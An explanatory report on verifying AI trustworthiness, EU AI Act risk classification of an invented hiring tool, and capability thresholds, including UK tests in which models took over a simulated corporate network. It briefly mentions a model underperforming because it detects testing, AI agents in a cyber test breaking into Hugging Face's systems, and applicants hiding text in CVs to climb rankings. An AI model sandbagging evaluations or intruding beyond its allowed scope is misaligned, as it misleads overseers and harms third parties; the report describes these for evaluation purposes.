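# Verifying that AI systems are trustworthy, and what risk classification can and cannot show

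## What trustworthiness, risk and verification mean

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence on whether the claims about it, or about its maker, are true. In risk classification, a regulator or developer sorts systems into groups by the harm they could do, and each group carries its own duties. People easily confuse the two, because a product that has gone through a legal procedure for "high-risk" systems sounds like one that somebody has found to be good.

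The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies a tool by what it is for. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example of high-risk systems. A tool that puts suitable job applicants near the top of an employer's list would therefore be in the same class as one that does hardly better than shuffling the applications. An employer would need other information to choose between them.

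*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI buyers face what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", a lemon being a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims alike, so a firm that paid for careful testing cannot charge more for it. Voluntary disclosure is of limited help. A firm that documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that risk. Buyers also have little reason to trust disclosures that nobody has checked.

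The paper's survey evidence on this point comes from investors, not employers. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% expected firms that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and the paper sets out to argue for certification, but the lemons argument depends little on the survey. It requires only that the seller know more than the buyer, as the maker of a hiring tool nearly always does.

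### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public, and 55% of the AI experts in the sample, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Those figures measure trust, not whether any particular hiring tool deserves it. An employer who likes the salesman may completely trust an inaccurate tool. The AI Act aims at trustworthiness. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act's stated purpose includes promoting trustworthy AI, but that it sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

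*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to its notes, verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. In ordinary speech, a person can be trustworthy without anyone being able to show it, but under this definition a hiring tool with excellent rankings is not trustworthy if its maker lets nobody measure them.

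The definition does not specify whose expectations count. An employer expects good hires, while applicants expect a fair hearing and privacy for their personal details. The notes add only that different characteristics matter in different contexts. Somebody has to state an expectation before anybody can check it. A second vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), accordingly defines a "specified requirement" as a need or expectation that someone has stated. Trustworthiness also comes in degrees, which the phrase "ability to meet" does not make clear. A fuller definition of trustworthiness is therefore the degree to which a system meets stated expectations in a way that others can check.

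### NIST's seven characteristics

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*. The questions in the right-hand column below apply them to the hiring tools.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What an employer might ask |
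|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so under the expected conditions | Do the applicants at the top of the list suit the job? |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Seldom an issue in hiring |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or recovers from them | Can an applicant climb the list by hiding text in a CV? |
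| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results | Do applicants learn that software ranked them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means | Can a recruiter see why one applicant ranks above another? |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design protects people's identity, dignity and control over their data | Who can read the CVs, and for how long? |
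| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The makers and users look for harmful bias and discrimination and act on them | Do equally suitable men and women get similar ranks? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, so an inaccurate tool is not trustworthy, however private and well documented it may be. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is accurate or fair, but without it, both are hard to check.

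Under NIST's framework, trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but those characteristics often conflict. For example, an employer who deletes all data on applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but can no longer compare results across ethnic groups. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but not which characteristic should take priority. NIST leaves that decision to human judgment, along with the choice of metrics and pass marks, so even careful verification depends on decisions that people have to make first.

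The list of seven characteristics above comes from version 1.0 of the framework and may change. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence" (NIST, 2026).

### Risk

The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Risk classes are coarser, grouping systems by the harm they could do and setting the duties that apply to each group. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, summarizes the principle as stricter regulation for higher risk. Spam filters and product suggestions are near the low end and face few rules or none.

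A system's risk class and its quality can vary independently. A spam filter that throws away half of its owner's real mail works badly but is still low-risk, and a hiring tool is high-risk even if it is accurate and works very well.

There is a complication, because by the Act's own definition of risk the two hiring tools are not equally risky. The inaccurate tool turns suitable people away more often, which makes the harm more probable. The shared class does not register this. It reflects the harm that tools of this kind could do, before anyone has measured how often a given tool does it. (Critics charge EU law with blurring the line between acceptable risk and trustworthiness.)

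### Verification, and who does it

In ISO/IEC's conformity-assessment vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim is truthful, and it can apply to past events or existing results. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool claims that last year the tool placed most of one employer's successful recruits in the top quarter of its list. Someone can verify that from records. But the buyer cares whether the tool will do the same next year for a different employer, and a claim about that requires validation.

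"Verification" also has a broader sense that covers both, which is using evidence to check whether a claim about a system or its maker is true. This sense is more useful for AI, and it does no harm as long as readers remember that past results support a claim about the future only if the two situations are similar enough, and that someone has to argue that they are.

The vocabulary sorts checks by who performs them:

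- A **first-party** check is one by the organisation that provides the product, or that is itself under examination.
- A **second-party** check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product. Customers are the obvious case, but ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups here, and regulators who act to protect the public.
- A **third-party** check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

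Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates third-party checks with a laboratory that tests a toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toymaker nor the buyer. The category depends on who controls the check. If the maker of a hiring tool brings in an outside consultant to run an internal audit on its behalf and under its control, the audit is still a first-party check.

The tool's maker has the best access to it but also the strongest motive to pass it. An employer knows its own vacancies and applicants but usually sees only the finished product. An outside examiner has less reason to favour the tool but depends on others for access to it. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An independent examiner may still be partial if it wants the client to hire it again.

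### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

These four terms are often used interchangeably, and car approval helps show how they differ. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the same comparison, noting that buyers rely on standards, tests and certificates rather than the dealer's word that a car is safe, and that people keep recording incidents once the model is on the road.

A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier and measures the forces on the dummy. An audit is broader, in that the auditor collects information and judges how far it meets requirements fixed in advance. An auditor might go through a factory's records to see whether it builds every car like the one in the crash test.

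Certification is a third party's statement, based on such checks, that the car meets the requirements. When the manufacturer makes that statement about its own car, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration", though it is commonly known as self-certification. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, none of these statements is a legal guarantee on its own.

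IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international forum for accreditation, notes that people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. These standards cover how an organisation manages quality and its effects on the environment, so a company can hold such a certificate and still make a poor product.

### The model, the system and the organisation

Claims about "an AI" can be about at least three things, the model, the system or the organisation, and evidence about one does not settle claims about the others. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, here a CV into a score. The system is the model in its setting, including the software around it, the settings the employer chose, the applicants who send in CVs and the recruiters who act on the resulting list. The organisation is the company that builds the tool or the one that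 uses it, including its staff, rules and records.

A hiring system can fail even if its model really does score very well on a test set of CVs. The employer's software may pass the model only the first page of each document, or the employer may use it to fill warehouse jobs when the test set came from office work. Conversely, a mediocre model may do little damage where a recruiter reads every application in full and treats the ranking as a hint. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that AI evaluators almost everywhere focus on a model's outputs, such as benchmark scores, and much less on what happens to people once the system is in use.

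Evidence that an organisation is well managed does not show that its product works, although good management makes that more likely. A company may keep exemplary records, hold regular reviews and train its staff, and still have a tool that, according to those records, ranks applicants little better than chance. A good product also does not show that the company is well managed. A firm whose tool is accurate today may have no procedure for checking updates, and so release the next version untested. Organisations also change, which can make earlier assessments of them out of date. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recall that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and that Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

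The same paper compares ten governance instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. It rates the standard strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life, but gives it no credit for evidence of real-world impact. The paper concludes that a system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, pass the AI Act's high-risk assessment and follow NIST's framework, and still bring no measurable benefit to its users. The ratings are the paper's own and come from desk research. They also reflect a demanding idea of trustworthiness, in which a high-stakes system should be shown to do good as well as avoid harm. Under the ISO/IEC definition, benefit counts only where stakeholders expect it. An employer who buys a hiring tool surely expects some benefit, and a certificate for how the tool's maker manages AI will not show whether the tool provides it.

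### The order of work

The employer with two brochures would start with the risk class, which determines what duties apply. The class depends on a system's purpose or, for some general-purpose models, on what the model can do. Next, someone has to turn "our tool is accurate and fair" into a claim precise enough to be proved false. The claim can then be tested, and someone can work out how much the results prove. Results from a test set may not hold among real applicants, so the tool also has to be checked in actual use. After that, an auditor can examine the whole record, and a certifier can issue a statement about it. The remaining question is whether knowing the risk class would have made any of these steps unnecessary.

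## Assigning a risk class from a system's purpose

Under the AI Act, a system's risk class depends mainly on what its provider says the system is for. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider determines the class itself before the first sale, and can usually do so without running the system.

The EU AI Act prohibits a few practices. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet a list of requirements, and most other systems face no mandatory requirements. Many accounts add a "limited-risk" class for systems with transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves this class out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend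 on what a model can do.

Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk. The most detailed guide to applying it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are still a draft, and they are not binding because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No report of its adoption had appeared by early December.

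### An invented hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a program that scores how well a CV matches a job description, from 0 to 100. An employer in the EU loads a job description and all the applications for that job, and the program gives the employer's recruiters a list of applicants sorted by score, highest first. The recruiters then decide whom to interview. The company's brochure, instructions and technical documentation all give the program's purpose as ranking applicants for office jobs so that recruiters can draw up a shortlist. The company is the provider, and the employer, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer.

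**Is it an AI system?** The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A trained model that scores CVs easily qualifies, but a program that lists applications in order of arrival presumably does not, so the Act would not apply to it.

**Does the Act prohibit the use?** The invented tool does none of the things Article 5 bans. One banned practice is inferring people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

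**Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?** Article 6(1) concerns products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product is of a kind that needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by following official standards, but that option does not change the system's risk class.

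A component can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, like a camera system that stops a robot when somebody walks into its cell. It can also be one because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose isn't safety, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

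For such components, someone has to work out what would happen if the system failed, because the provider's description is not enough to determine the risk class. The danger has to be more than theoretical, but nobody has to measure how often the system fails. Article 6(1) does not apply to the hiring tool because it is not part of any regulated product.

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, not everything in an area. For example, software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements relates to employment, but the European Commission places it outside the list. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it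 under conditions set by the Act.

Point 4(a) of the annex covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission's job matching and ranking tools fall under this point, and the invented tool is one of them.

The recruiters' freedom to overrule the list does not change the tool's risk class. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and it treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them from the class. The classification also does not depend on whether anybody has used the tool yet.

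**Does the exception apply?** Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt an Annex III system that does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by polishing a text that somebody has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
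- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, but the Commission wants providers to read all four narrowly, in light of the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if it meets a condition. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

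The invented tool is high-risk because it fails on both counts. In the Commission's reading, a system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and scoring how well somebody suits a job means evaluating that person.

### What a provider must record to use the exception

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and must register the system in an EU database. Neither step requires a test result. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III. It should also state which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling.

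The 2026 amendments shortened the list of information that goes into the database but kept both duties, and national authorities can still request the assessment itself. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. Because providers assess their own systems, an entry there shows that the provider has claimed the exception but not that any authority has agreed. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can later re-examine the class, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

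### The same software with another purpose

Now suppose the company sells the same program to jobseekers. A jobseeker loads one CV and a batch of vacancies, and gets the vacancies ranked from best match to worst. Nobody else sees the list. The European Commission places such tools outside Annex III because the candidate starts and manages their use, outside the employer's control.

The program is therefore high-risk in one product and not in the other, although both use the same code and give a CV the same score against a given vacancy. The company does not have to register the jobseekers' version, because that duty applies to systems on the Annex III list that use the exception, and this one is not on the list.

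The difference is sensible because a recruiter who relies on a bad ranking can shut somebody out of a job without that person ever knowing, while a jobseeker with a bad list loses some time and perhaps misses a few good vacancies. The Commission also points to the imbalance of power and information between employers and applicants. Purpose is therefore a reasonable guide to how much harm a tool could do.

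Relabelling does not always succeed. The Commission exempts software that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search, so the company might try to market its tool as a CV database. But the program would still score applicants, and the company would have to remove the scoring to use the exemption honestly. Selling a database and a ranking module that work together would not avoid this requirement, because the Commission judges such a combination as a whole.

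An employer could also buy the jobseekers' version and use it to rank applicants. The European Commission notes that an employer who changes the purpose in this way takes on the provider's legal duties. Under the amended Act, the original company must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

The Commission considers a system's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation together. A company that still markets its system to recruiters therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable.

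The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar, since many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment and other Annex III fields. The rule makes false labels harder to sustain, but it works mainly by comparing a provider's documents with one another. It is therefore less likely to affect a provider whose documents are consistent, however its customers use the product.

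### Probability, severity and "risk hacking"

Nobody estimated the probability or severity of harm at any step in classifying the hiring tool, though the Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Legislators had already made that judgment for whole categories of use when they drew up the lists. Gasiola and colleagues examine what calculating risk for a particular system would require. They find that the EU has published no official method and that each part of the definition has several possible meanings.

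A provider estimating the probability of harm has to decide which event to measure, such as harm from a single use or at least one harm in a year. Suppose each use of a system has a 0.01% chance of harming someone, independently of other uses, and people use it 20,000 times a year. The probability of at least one harm during the year is then 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low one will quote the probability per use.

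The risk estimate also depends on how much data the provider collects. If a provider estimates the probability of harm as the share of past uses that caused harm, and has recorded none, it will estimate the risk as zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards providers for collecting little data. One of the alternatives they mention is to use the upper end of the range of probabilities consistent with the data. Providers would then have a reason to collect more data, because the range is wide when data are scarce.

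Severity is even harder to assess, because losing control over one's personal data leaves no visible injury and people differ in how much it troubles them. Courts do sometimes put a price on such harms. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data abroad. Money would provide a common unit, but a loss of free expression is hard to value in euros. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of pricing them.

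That leaves the combination. The best-known method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. A "severity-first" method begins with severity and estimates probability only for systems whose possible harm is bad enough. The two can rank the same systems differently, as this invented example shows, with one possible harm for each system:

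| System | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected risk | Rank by expected risk | Rank by severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the threshold for high risk is an expected risk of 1.5, system A is high-risk and system B is not. If a regulator examines only systems with a severity of at least 100, it will examine B and never estimate A's probability.

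The ranking by expected risk also depends on the severity scale. Suppose we rate the harm from B at 3,000 instead of 1,000. B's harm is still the worse of the two, but B's expected risk rises to 3 and B overtakes A. If people can agree only on which harms are worse, and not on how much worse, multiplying gives a ranking that depends on arbitrary numbers. The severity-first ranking avoids this problem, although someone still has to choose its threshold.

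Gasiola and colleagues infer from the Act's lists that it implies an approach that puts severity first but also weighs the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. With a few exceptions, the police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, even when harm is improbable in a given case. Emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but allowed for medical reasons, although it is just as intrusive, and they take this to show that a good purpose can lower the risk class. Their account of how the lists came about is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, and the Act contains no such calculation.

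They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever interpretation of risk gives them a lower class. They argue from incentives and present no case of a provider doing it. How far providers could do this depends on a disputed reading of Article 6(3). Gasiola and colleagues take the exception to mean that a listed system may leave the high-risk class if its probability of harm proves to be low. According to the European Commission, there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, and the four conditions are the whole test. If the final guidelines keep that position, a provider will gain nothing under Article 6(3) from a low estimate of the probability of harm and will have more to gain from a flattering description of the system's purpose and tasks.

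Estimates of risk matter elsewhere in the Act. The Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way that is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and the provider has to judge what is likely. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Risk hacking could therefore affect how much a provider does to reduce risk, even where it cannot change the system's class.

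### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the Annex III list, such as the hiring tool, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For regulated products and their safety components, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The postponement includes the classification rules in Article 6, so a provider that classifies its hiring tool in December 2026 is doing so before the law requires it. EU data protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to hiring in the meantime.

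The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs an outside check only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1). The Commission's non-binding draft of May 2026 had already interpreted "safety function" in much the same way, so on that point the change mainly turns the interpretation into law. Detailed requirements for AI in machinery will come through the EU's machinery law.

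The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider lawfully sold the first unit of that type and model before that date, even if a particular customer bought a copy later. (The draft guidelines still give an outdated cut-off of 2 August 2026.) Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

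If the invented company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. In 2029, an employer might compare two tools with the same purpose and risk class, only one of which has had to meet those requirements. The rule also gives providers a reason not to change old designs, because a company that rebuilt its model to remove a bias could lose the exemption if the rebuilding counted as a significant change.

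### What the procedure leaves unmeasured

A provider can find most of what it needs to classify a system in its own documents and the text of the law. The table pairs each fact that can affect the class with something related that nobody has to measure for classification.

| What can affect the class | What nobody has to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the program infers its outputs from its inputs | Whether the outputs are accurate |
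| Whether the provider intends the ranking for recruiters or for jobseekers | How often recruiters follow the ranking |
| Whether the program evaluates people | Whether equally suitable men and women get similar scores |
| Whether a component's failure could endanger someone | How often the component fails |
| What the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising promise | What customers do with the product |

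Some of this measurement comes later. According to the European Commission, the high-risk requirements are meant to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended" and that providers assess and reduce the risks. A high-risk class therefore obliges a provider to produce evidence once the rules apply to its system. The jobseekers' version of the invented tool produces exactly the same scores, but its provider will not have that obligation unless the tool's purpose changes.

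## Assigning a risk class from what a model can do

A general-purpose AI model can draft contracts, fix software and summarise medical papers, and the company that trains it cannot list everything its customers will do with it. Its purpose cannot determine its risk class until somebody builds a product on it, so regulators and developers classify such models by capability. The EU infers capability from the amount of computation used in training, while OpenAI and Anthropic test for particular dangerous abilities.

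### The EU's compute threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

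training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. If the developer stops at 8 trillion tokens, the total is about 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply, although the two models would probably be about equally capable.

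EU legislators chose the figure, and the Commission can amend it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the class unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

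Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test. However, better data and methods yield more ability from the same amount of compute, and developers can train a small model on a large model's answers using little compute. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't add to the training compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning have unlocked new capabilities "without as much training" as before.

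The total compute used to train a model does not show which abilities it has. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ widely in chemistry or programming, depending on what they trained on. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a computer network.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI writes its own thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. There are two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They concern only very severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The cybersecurity thresholds are as follows:

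| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone |
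| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development, guard against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified what would be sufficient |

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for further evidence, such as attempts by human experts or an outside evaluation. The group weighs all the available evidence, so no single score decides the class. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but Constantin (2026) writes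 in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that takes actions by itself).

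By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

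Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development is debatable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI paused partly because AI agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It restarted the large run on 28 August. If its new security requirements amount to the Critical standard that the framework had left for later, the company kept to the rule. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision, and in September it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions.

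### Anthropic's thresholds and the changes of February 2026

Anthropic also sets its own thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for dangers including help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because its tests were inconclusive. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

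At that time, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment, though crossing a threshold still counts as evidence of danger. The new version separates the steps Anthropic intends to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports that consider a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk together.

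### The UK's test of the Astra models

OpenAI ran its own tests on Astra before rating it Critical, so outside evidence is valuable. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results for GPT-6 Astra, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use a way into a company network where nobody has deliberately left one.

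The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a security company helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. The testers told the model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no other guidance.

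GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes its one failure to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models did their own security research during the runs and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier simulated networks.

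AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted. It also concludes that AI's cyber abilities have advanced rapidly since April 2026. The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the test closely matches the second way of reaching that level, which is a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. It is weaker evidence about the first way, which requires unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems.

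Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI defender to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that these advantages were not enough by themselves, but nobody can tell from the published runs how often the Astra models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

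The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The test therefore shows that the models can defeat good defences when nobody is fighting back, but not how they would do against an alert security team.

### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

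A single success can show that a model has an ability, as long as the tester reports the conditions accurately. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had too little time, poor tools or bad luck. It may also have performed below its real level because it detected that it was being tested.

Luck can mislead a tester who makes only a few attempts. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 0.7^3, or about 34%, chance of seeing only failures.

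Rare successes are even harder to detect. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, it has about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of failing 12 times in a row, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

More attempts do not help if the test set-up limits what the model can do. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best supporting software available. Even so, it treats the result of any one round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute was then using. The earlier version may have been unable to do this, but its failures soon stopped being a reliable guide to what Mythos Preview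 could not do.

A test's difficulty also affects whether it reveals differences between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, includes attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a tester who used only those would have found no difference between the models.

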